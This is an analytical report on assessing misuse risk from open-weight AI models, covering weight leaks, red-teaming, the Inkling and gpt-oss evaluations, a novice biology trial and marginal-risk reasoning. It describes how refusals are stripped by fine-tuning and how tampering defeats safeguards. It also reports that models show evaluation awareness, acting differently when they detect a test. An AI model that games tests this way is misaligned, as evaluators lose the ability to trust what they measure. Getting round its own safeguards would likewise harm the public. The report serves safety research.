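Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. After reading a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought its scope remained somewhat unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced a safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. Adoption is voluntary, and the safe harbour covers only systems the organisation owns or controls.

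CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their research programmes. OpenAI chooses outside red-teamers by application and decides which of them to use, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find but asks to coordinate the timing.

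Shared reporting is less advanced. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents FLARE-AI, a working demo of a system for reporting AI flaws and incidents. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave concluded in August 2026 that researchers had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks.

American law offers researchers little protection. In August 2026 disclose.io, a project that urges organisations to publish rules for reporting vulnerabilities, reviewed ten state AI bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten contained a safe harbour for good-faith security research that uses an advanced model. The review is mainly about people who use AI to test other systems, but it notes that the bills' good-faith clauses don't cover independent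 testing either.

The Justice Department tells federal prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security researchers, but its policy gives researchers no enforceable right. In January 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, recommended a safe harbour for outside safety researchers in draft voluntary guidance, which it had not finished by August 2026. California does require a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents.

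The EU has done more to create demand for outside testing. The final version of its Code of Practice requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to seek external evaluation in most cases, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

Vetted researchers need a safe harbour less than outsiders do, because their agreement already authorises the tests. Their bigger worry is being left off the next list of approved researchers. Of these proposals, letting someone other than the developer choose the researchers would help them most.

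### How LLaMA and a Mistral model got out

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. Applicants had to accept a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, and Meta said it would approve them case by case. On 3 March someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the model, Computing reported in *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Copies soon appeared on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests.

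Meta told reporters that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. That statement does not establish whether an approved researcher broke the terms or someone got the weights by deceit. Vetting may also have failed in other ways. One software engineer and 4chan user turned a version of LLaMA into a chatbot on Discord, and its users prompted it to produce hate speech. He said he had downloaded the model legitimately. If he meant that Meta had approved him, then Meta had given access to someone who used the model this way, and he had not needed the leak.

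Two US senators wrote to Meta complaining that its vetting seemed to have been minimal and asking how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023). They complained without knowing those facts, but a leak within a week makes the complaint hard to dismiss.

The Mistral leak is better explained. Around 28 January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar model on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that it was an old Mistral model built on Llama 2, and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. VentureBeat and The Decoder both reported this from his post, so they aren't independent evidence, but he was in a good position to know.

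This customer had commercial access, so the leak didn't interrupt a research stage. But it shows that a developer can approve an organisation and still know little about the people inside it who can copy the file. If each person with access has an independent 1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with four people and about 63% with 100. A developer who wants a wide variety of researchers to examine the weights has to accept more of this risk or find ways to reduce it.

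Mensch said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a model. A developer that marks each recipient's copy differently may be able to trace a leak, which may deter some people from leaking. But a watermark can't undo a leak, and Casper and colleagues report that common changes to a model, such as compressing or fine-tuning it, can make current watermarks undetectable.

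### What a leak does to the evidence

LLaMA leaked a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers. Under terms like those for GPT-2, the first progress report would have been due three weeks later. Findings from any research that took months would have arrived long after the public had the weights. Researchers could continue their work, and their findings could still help people defend themselves, but Meta could no longer use them to decide whether the public should get this model.

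Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all". He said it was still fairly closed to the public, but every malicious actor who looked for it could get it. Meta could still refuse applications, but this would mainly have kept out people unwilling to use a leaked copy.

A leak can also release a model before its safeguards are ready. The senators noted that ChatGPT refused to write a message asking someone for money while pretending to be their son, but LLaMA wrote it. A developer may reasonably give researchers a version without refusals, since they need to see what the model can do. If that version leaks, people who misuse it won't have to remove the safeguards first.

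In return, the developer learns a little about how the public uses the model. Soon after LLaMA leaked, someone ran its largest version on a single data-centre processor, and a programmer got a smaller one working on a laptop. By June people had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. No group of vetted researchers could have shown how quickly the public would adapt the model to cheaper hardware. But most people who discuss such projects publicly are hobbyists, and fraudsters have no reason to disclose how they use the model.

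Even if every recipient keeps to the terms, a rival can end the restricted-access stage by building a similar model. By August 2019, three months before it released the full version of GPT-2, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

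## What can red-teaming and capability tests show about public misuse?

Before a release, researchers can gather three main kinds of evidence about how people might misuse a model: red-teaming results, capability scores and uplift trials, which compare how people perform with and without the model. All three mostly concern one step between access and harm, where someone gets the model to do the task. But a positive or negative result means something different for each.

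### Red-teaming finds failures but doesn't count them

When a red team bypasses a safeguard, it proves that the safeguard can fail. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, describes working with OpenAI to test GPT-5 before release. It found that the model's safeguards against helping with weapons were stronger than those of earlier models such as o3. It still bypassed every safeguard that operated in real time, and OpenAI dealt with the weakness before deployment. One bypass gave OpenAI enough reason to fix the weakness, even without knowing how many other people would have found it.

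A red-team success doesn't show how often people would exploit the weakness it exposes, because that also depends on how many people try and what they ask for. Suppose testers write 200 requests for help with fraud and a model complies with 30. That 15% compliance rate depends on which requests the testers chose. A fraudster who only wants translations may get help every time, while one who asks for a complete scheme may never get it.

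Red-teaming a model's refusals also reveals less when the developer plans to publish the weights. FAR.AI found a flaw in safeguards that OpenAI runs on its own servers, where OpenAI could fix it. A developer can't fix safeguards on a downloaded copy, so before publishing the weights it needs to know whether the model's harmful output would be useful. Only red-teamers who know the subject can judge that.

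A failed red-team attempt is weaker evidence, and how weak depends on what the testers could do to the model. The UK AI Security Institute points out that auditors who only send inputs and read outputs can't assess the risks of a modified model. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, which evaluators call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the company's assessments, records that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed by May 2026. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators now need to examine models' internals for this reason. Apollo is worried about models that deceive their developers, but the same problem could affect misuse tests if a model refuses an obvious tester and helps a criminal whose request looks routine.

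Even thorough red-teaming does not test how many people want to cause harm, what access they have to the model, how able they are to carry out a plan, or what defences they would meet.

### What a capability score measures

A capability score shows how well a model does a task the testers chose. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks from AI, tested pre-release versions of a model with questions ranging from general biology to practical troubleshooting with dangerous agents. The newer version beat previous best scores. SecureBio rightly specified expert actors when it concluded that the models' potential to help them with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern.

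Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly and a laboratory procedure has ten steps, each as hard as one of the questions. If the errors are independent, the chance that the model gets all ten steps right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. An expert would probably notice a bad step and correct it. A novice might follow it, fail, and not know which of the ten steps was wrong.

Capability tests on persuasion have a similar limit. Cornell's study measured how credible readers found GPT-2's articles, but it did not show whether any propagandist would use the model.

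A low score can help rule out a harm if skilled testers tried hard to get the model to do the task with its refusals removed. But *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that testers sometimes work under significant time constraints before a release, and other people may later build tools that make the same model more capable. The test must also match the misuse in question, because a model that fails every test of malware writing could still be good at managing a scam centre's schedules.

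### The outside tests of Inkling

In July 2026 Thinking Machines published the weights of two models, Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. It had given four outside organisations early access to Inkling for testing:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse, meaning violations of the company's specification for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
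- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, evaluation awareness and sabotage by the model itself.

According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no capabilities in Inkling that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models, and they didn't find its safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models. The company had also run its own tests, including some on variants fine-tuned to stop refusing, and concluded that release was not likely to add material risk.

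Only two of the four areas concern misuse. The other two cover problems such as a chatbot harming a suicidal user or a model sabotaging its operator, which don't involve a person who sets out to hurt someone else. The evidence about deliberate misuse therefore comes from Scale AI, FAR.AI and Thinking Machines' own tests. The company doesn't mention any trial in which people tried to do a harmful task with and without Inkling.

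It also doesn't state whether the four organisations held the weights or used the model on a server. "Early access" could mean either. If the testers could only send prompts, they tested a model with refusals that anyone who downloads the weights can remove, and all the evidence about modified versions comes from the company.

Thinking Machines brought in specialists to do the testing, not academics who had applied for access with their own research questions. Specialists are probably better at finding dangerous capabilities quickly. But the company assigned the areas to test and published the conclusion, so the exercise shows little about what a more varied group of vetted researchers would have chosen to investigate.

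Outsiders can't check much of the comparison, because Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) summarizes what the company assessed for biological and cyber capability but gives no scores. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI laboratories. The card does include scores from two tests of how models respond to harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, all nine models in the table scored between 98.0% and 99.8%, so the test barely distinguishes them. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, Inkling scored 78.0%, while the other open-weight models ranged from 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 77.6% for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The FORTRESS scores support the claim that Inkling's safeguards weren't weaker than its rivals', but they matter less than they seem to because Thinking Machines accepts that refusals don't last once the weights are public.

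Models can differ in their hardware requirements as well as their capability. The compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 GB of graphics memory. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) puts the same requirement at 180 GB for the smaller model, which a single high-end processor can supply. Yet Inkling-Small scores slightly higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair (80.2% against 77.6%). More people can therefore run a model of roughly equal skill, which raises $a$, the share of would-be misusers who can get it.

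Thinking Machines says that it considered accessibility and that people could already download models of comparable or greater strength. The card partly supports this, because DeepSeek V4 Flash is about the same size as Inkling-Small and has the same score on a general capability index. Inkling-Small therefore made Inkling's abilities cheaper to run, but people with the same hardware could already run a similar model.

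### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest public trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core steps were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

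Four people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group, who didn't have them (6.6%). The difference means almost nothing with so few successes, since two more in the language model group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for that group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

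Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed than did. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't rule out that the models doubled those odds.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers monitored. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they tended to succeed about six days earlier. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62,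 so the effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. The team had registered a different test in advance, which is a reason to give this analysis less weight, but it uses much more of the data than a comparison of four people with five.

The researchers studied novices because experts can't stand in for them. They couldn't recruit people who wanted to make a weapon or let beginners handle a dangerous pathogen, so participants worked under supervision with a harmless virus from the adeno-associated virus family. The researchers also required safety training and obtained approval from an ethics board. Staff enforced the safety rules but gave no technical help. Supervision also made the comparison fairer, since the organisers could block language models for the internet group and assess samples without knowing whose they were.

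These precautions made the trial easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and left out the work of obtaining materials and combining the separate tasks into one project. A lone novice attempting an attack would have a much harder time. But the participants also worked alone, weren't allowed to study the tasks at home, and had to stop after eight weeks. Those who got further with a model's help might have finished if they'd had more time. Half of the participants came from biological fields, so they weren't representative of the public.

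The trial therefore covers more of the chain than red-teaming or a capability score. It tests whether people can get useful help and whether they can act on it in the lab, which is part of $e$ (the share who carry the plan out). It doesn't test how many people want to do this, how they would get supplies, or whether the police would stop them.

The results apply to the models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only on day 28. The organisers had turned off the filters for dangerous requests, so the test was closer to open-weight use than it would have been with ordinary accounts. But participants couldn't fine-tune the models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

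Later models could change the result most in tasks where the earlier ones made mistakes, such as DNA assembly, where they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Hong and colleagues mention newer specialised tools that make significantly fewer of these errors. But better text won't necessarily teach someone to handle cells. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single language model, and those who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture. Whether that remains true will depend on how well the models explain physical work and how well people learn to use them.

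A developer would struggle to fit a trial like this into a research-only stage. The practical work took eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. By then, several developers had released newer models.

### Marginal risk

The Inkling tests compared a model with other models, while Hong and colleagues compared models with the internet. Both are ways of estimating marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to assess it for open-weight models. In terms of the earlier product, marginal risk is

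$$\Delta H = H_{\text{with release}} - H_{\text{without release}}$$

A model that explains how a pathogen spreads may seem alarming, but if Wikipedia contains the same explanation, publishing the model may add nothing.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing whether open-weight models add to the risk of misuse. An analyst identifies the threat and who might carry it out, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open-weight models add risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of those six could show on its own that open-weight models had increased the risk, though the gaps didn't make the studies wrong.

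Kapoor and colleagues judged that the risk added by open-weight models varied across their example harms. They considered it substantial for fake sexual images, even though people had long made these with Photoshop and simpler AI tools, and one Telegram bot alone had produced more than 100,000. People could fine-tune open-weight image models to depict a particular person, non-experts could then use the result, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop. They judged the added risk low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new models too.

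The second judgement depended on an explicit assumption by Kapoor and colleagues that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption needs checking again. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Claude Mythos Preview is a closed model, so these findings aren't evidence of harm from open weights. But an analyst could no longer simply reuse the 2024 conclusion for an open-weight model with similar skills.

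Kapoor and colleagues also recognise that their framework can't settle a release decision, because it doesn't weigh benefits and covers only risks that someone has already thought of.

Even for a known harm, a percentage can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The novice trial's estimate of 1.4 has the same problem. It could mean almost no extra harm if hardly anyone attempts such work, and the trial doesn't show how many people do.

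### How small steps can add up

Suppose a developer may publish any model that raises the risk by no more than 10% over the models already available. Once it does so, its model becomes part of the baseline for the next developer. If every release uses the full allowance and nothing else changes, the risk after $k$ releases is

$$R_k = R_0 \times 1.1^k$$

After eight releases, the risk has more than doubled, even though every developer followed the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises this objection about open-weight models specifically and calls such comparisons a "slippery slope". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Each model can look safe against the later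 baseline while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

The 10% figure is invented, and the risk doesn't have to rise this way. A new model adds no risk if it gives misusers nothing they lacked, however many similar models came before it. Defences may also improve between releases. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* stresses the work of banks, social media platforms, security companies and firms that control the ingredients of weapons, and argues that a fixation on safeguards inside models leads to rules that hold back open-weight development.

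But these steps are hard to measure. The novice trial, with 153 participants, would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. If a developer with a similarly weak test finds "no meaningful difference" and releases its model, the true increase could be well above 10%. Several such releases could add up to a large increase that no single test detected.

Releasing a model may also increase misuse even when an equally capable one is already available. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examine companies that let themselves weaken their safeguards if a competitor has already released a similar model with weaker ones. They say misuse would stay the same if misusers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using the two together. They doubt that the first two conditions always hold and think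 the third is unlikely to hold.

A developer that compares a new open-weight model with existing ones only by test scores will miss other ways the new model could contribute to misuse. A fraudster who has never heard of the most dangerous model on Hugging Face may still download a famous company's new one. A small model may be easier to run. Someone might also use one model for its knowledge and another for its skill with images or sound.

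Some definitions of risk make the problem worse. Williams and colleagues report that under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reaches the critical level only if a threat "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two models can each enable the same attack, neither is critical, because the attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the rule. They compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who gets cancer after exposure at several asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause it. Each mine could argue that its asbestos made no difference, but courts in some countries would hold all of them liable.

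The developer with the lowest standards can also set the baseline for everyone else. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls one developer's comparison a "moving target", and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open-weight models within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Any later developer could then use those models as its baseline. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects on moral grounds that other people's behaviour is a poor excuse for endangering lives. It criticises the general acceptance of this reasoning more than any one company's decision.

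It is hard to judge a single release without comparing the model with those already available. If misusers have an equally good substitute, withholding the model protects nobody from misuse and deprives everyone else of its benefits. The objection to such comparisons is much stronger when the latest models are the only baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use inconsistent baselines and warns that shifting baselines may hide a rise in total risk.

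A developer could report two comparisons, one with the best models already available and one with a fixed baseline from before modern AI. The second comparison is feasible for at least some harms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk without AI of attacks such as ransomware against small firms, then estimates how much risk AI adds.

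Thinking Machines concluded from its tests that Inkling added little to the open-weight models of July 2026. In the novice trial, Hong and colleagues found that the leading closed models of mid-2025 probably gave novices a modest advantage over using the internet alone. Neither measured the advantage that the open-weight models of July 2026 give over the internet alone, so readers can't combine the two results to estimate Inkling's total effect. A trial could measure that effect directly by comparing three groups, one using the internet alone, one using the best existing open-weight model, and one using the new model. It would need many more than 153 people to detect a small difference between the two models.

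## What does fine-tuning the weights add to the evidence?

While preparing to release gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on long written questions about biological threats. The model scored about zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI's researchers then fine-tuned it to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and its score rose above the human expert level of about 20%. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report this result in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They criticise the usual way of estimating the harm from an open-weight model, which is to count how often it refuses unsafe requests. That count describes only the model as released, and anyone who downloads the weights can change the model.

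A model can score zero because it refuses or because it doesn't know the answer. Removing refusals is much easier for a misuser than teaching the model biology it doesn't know, which takes specialist data. Researchers who can only send prompts may struggle to tell the two causes apart. Those who can retrain the model, either with the weights or through a fine-tuning service on the developer's servers, can remove the refusals and see whether it can answer. The UK AI Security Institute calls capability tests after hostile fine-tuning a crucial step before an open-weight release.

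Researchers can retrain a model to test whether its safeguards survive, or whether the modified model can do anything newly dangerous. Weak safeguards don't necessarily make a model more dangerous to release. Suppose a researcher removes every refusal from a small model in an afternoon, and it will then write any scam message. Its safeguards have failed completely, but a fraudster gains almost nothing from it if people can already download a dozen models that write equally good messages. Suppose another model is far better at hacking than anything available, and its refusals take a month to remove. Its safeguards are stronger, but releasing it is more dangerous because one group could do the month's work and share the result.

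### Do safeguards survive retraining?

So far, safeguards in open-weight models mostly don't withstand tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with many variations of each. Every model was vulnerable to at least one kind, including five versions of a Llama model to which other researchers had added special defences. The main comparison covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than Inkling's 975 billion, but the safeguards failed at every size in that range.

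Hossain and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model kept most of its general ability. Clumsy retraining can produce a model that agrees to every request but is too damaged to give useful help. A tester who only counted refusals would mistake that model for a dangerous one.

The inventors of defences have often reported much better results than this, with models withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile training. Casper and colleagues compared these reports with what happened when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence. The best defences have held for only several hundred training steps under those attacks, even when they were designed specifically to resist tampering. Defences that lasted longer tended to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency.

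These figures use different units, so the gap may be narrower than it looks. A training step usually processes several examples at once, so several hundred steps can cover several thousand examples. Hossain and colleagues give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look wide, but they take the comparison from Casper and colleagues, and the two papers share authors. Hossain and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence, because defences that had looked strong in their inventors' tests failed against a wider range of attacks.

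This can happen even when the inventors are honest, because a team that builds a defence will probably test it against the attacks it had in mind while building it. Casper and colleagues note that a safeguard can resist some kinds of tampering and fail against others. Outsiders bring different attacks and have no stake in the defence, which is a strong reason to give them the weights before release, while the developer can still act on what they find.

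### Can a developer leave the dangerous knowledge out?

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so a developer might try to keep the model from learning dangerous material at all. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea and is the basis for the UK AI Security Institute's finding that filtered training data gave more than ten times the resistance of defences added afterwards. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents related to biological threats. They used a keyword search to find suspect documents. In one version they removed all of these, about 8% of the main training text, and in another they used a small classifier to keep some harmless ones towards the end of training.

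The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests and much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models were still more resistant to this than models with defences added after training. Training on harmless encyclopedia text didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge either, but it quickly stopped the added defences from working.

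But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant paper's summary with each question. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read a passage and find the answer in it. Another defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the topic, did stop the models from using the summaries. None of the defences worked when the researchers combined retraining with the summaries.

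It is uncertain how much this weakness would help a misuser. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a document can also read it without the model. That argument is convincing when one summary contains the whole solution, as it did in their test, but less so for a project that involves finding dozens of papers, judging which are reliable and combining them. Casper and colleagues expect that a model with knowledge of a field would search better than one without it, as human experts do, but they knew of no direct test in large models. A vetted researcher with the weights of a filtered model could run such a test by giving the model a search tool and a long task.

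Other researchers also need to check the resistance to retraining. The team that filtered the data also ran the attacks, and Casper and colleagues' comparison is a reason to be cautious about that. O'Brien and colleagues accept that different attacks would probably extract more. Their models were also weaker than other open models of a similar size, and a more capable model might infer some of what the filter removed.

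OpenAI had less success with data filtering. It filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology-related collections by about half. It did not make the same cuts for its closed model o4-mini, so Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better at biology. After they removed both models' refusals, the two performed about equally well. Perhaps the remaining half of the material was enough to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed almost everything their filter caught. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of a filter matter, but developers publish too little about their filters to compare them precisely.

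Filtering training data also works better against some misuses than others. To help with a virus, a model needs precise facts that come from a small share of its training documents. A romance scam needs fluent, friendly messages, and a developer can't remove the texts that teach a model to write those without ruining the model for everyone else.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In a worst-case fine-tuning test, evaluators train a model for harmful use to estimate what a capable misuser could get from it. Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the other danger that OpenAI tracks, because the model's ability at that was far from a worrying level and a little more training was unlikely to change this.

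OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had expert staff, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They wanted to know whether such an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers compared the resulting model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. In biology, they also compared it with human experts.

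**Biology.** The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had given it extra training for this task. On further tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the most capable open-weight model, though often by a small margin. On a test built from procedures scientists had used in their own laboratories, gpt-oss clearly beat the other open-weight models both before and after the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available.

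Fine-tuning barely helped with cybersecurity. The original model had never refused OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. On simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising ideas too early, which have little to do with hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

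OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either domain. OpenAI then released it.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but didn't do the same to the rival open-weight models. This unequal comparison makes their conclusion safer, because the rivals would probably have scored higher after similar training, and gpt-oss would then have added even less to what people could already download.

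The tests themselves are a more serious weakness. OpenAI defines High in biology by what novices could achieve with a model's help, but no novices took part. The researchers inferred the risk from the model's answers to mostly harmless questions about important steps. In the Cambridge laboratory trial, far fewer novices succeeded than the organisers had expected, which shows how unreliable such inferences can be. Relying on that expectation would have overstated the danger, but other inferences could understate it.

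### How much could outsiders check?

OpenAI says it asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the fine-tuning, because the work took so many resources. One reviewer was METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine, including at least part of each of the six that METR considered most urgent. For example, METR recommended extra checks on the test of errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier version of that test had overstated models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

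According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert level on three of the four biology tests, so the test of laboratory procedures seemed especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them or its reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not that o3 itself was safely below High.

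The review had other limits. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved its report before publication. METR says the approval process didn't change its conclusions, though OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study.

A developer that wants to release a model benefits if its own researchers fail to make the model dangerous. There is no sign that OpenAI held back, and Wallace and colleagues say they used the company's most effective internal training methods. But inventors of defences have also tested their own work, and outsiders have often got different results. Most vetted researchers couldn't afford to repeat a million-dollar test, but they could try a cheaper method the developer hadn't thought of. If it worked better, the developer would know that its estimate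 of the danger was too low.

### Inkling's fine-tuned variants

Casper and colleagues found fine-tuning tests of this kind reported only for gpt-oss. About four months later, in July 2026, Thinking Machines reported some of its own. The company arranged outside tests, and it also fine-tuned versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its weapons and cybersecurity evaluations. It says these variants gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

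The training Thinking Machines describes only taught the models to comply, although the company calls this a study of worst-case capabilities. Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. The Inkling result is therefore good evidence that the models' refusals weren't hiding an exceptional ability, but weaker evidence about what an attacker with specialist data could add. The company hasn't published the variants' scores or how much it spent on training them, so outsiders can't tell how hard it tried.

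A finding of "no new uplift" also depends on when the comparison was made. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models of mid-2025, and Thinking Machines compared Inkling with those available a year later. Because small increases in risk can accumulate over several releases, Wallace and colleagues recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

### When is the result a ceiling?

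People often read a worst-case test as an upper limit on what misusers could get from a model. Let $M(r)$ be the most that anyone with resources $r$ could make the model do, where resources include money, skill, data and tools. If the testers have resources $r_{\text{test}}$ and achieve a score of $S$, then

$$S \le M(r_{\text{test}})$$

The testers' score is always a lower bound on what the model can do, because they may have fallen short of the best possible result. It is also an upper bound on what a particular misuser can achieve with the model if he has no more resources than the testers and they came close to the best result their resources allowed.

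The gpt-oss result was probably close to the most that a lone fraudster or an untrained extremist could have achieved by fine-tuning the model in August 2025. Neither had a million dollars to spend on training or OpenAI's staff to do it, and Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their data took more expertise than a novice would have. It was only the minimum that a state weapons programme could have achieved, because a state might have unpublished laboratory results to train on and could spend far more than the study assumed.

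Data may limit attackers more than computing power does, because extra training steps are cheap and good training material is harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues cite a report that a fairly harmless set of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity material, made for research, cost more than $200,000 to produce, including its tests. Dangerous material might cost more, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need. A test that uses only public data is therefore weak evidence of what a group with its own data could do.

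Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why their result may not be the best possible. Their training sets were small and had gaps. For instance, they had plenty of puzzles about codes and ciphers but no examples of attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software. The model used simple tools, although other researchers had found that software that tracks progress and divides up the work can improve results. An attacker might also do further basic training on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

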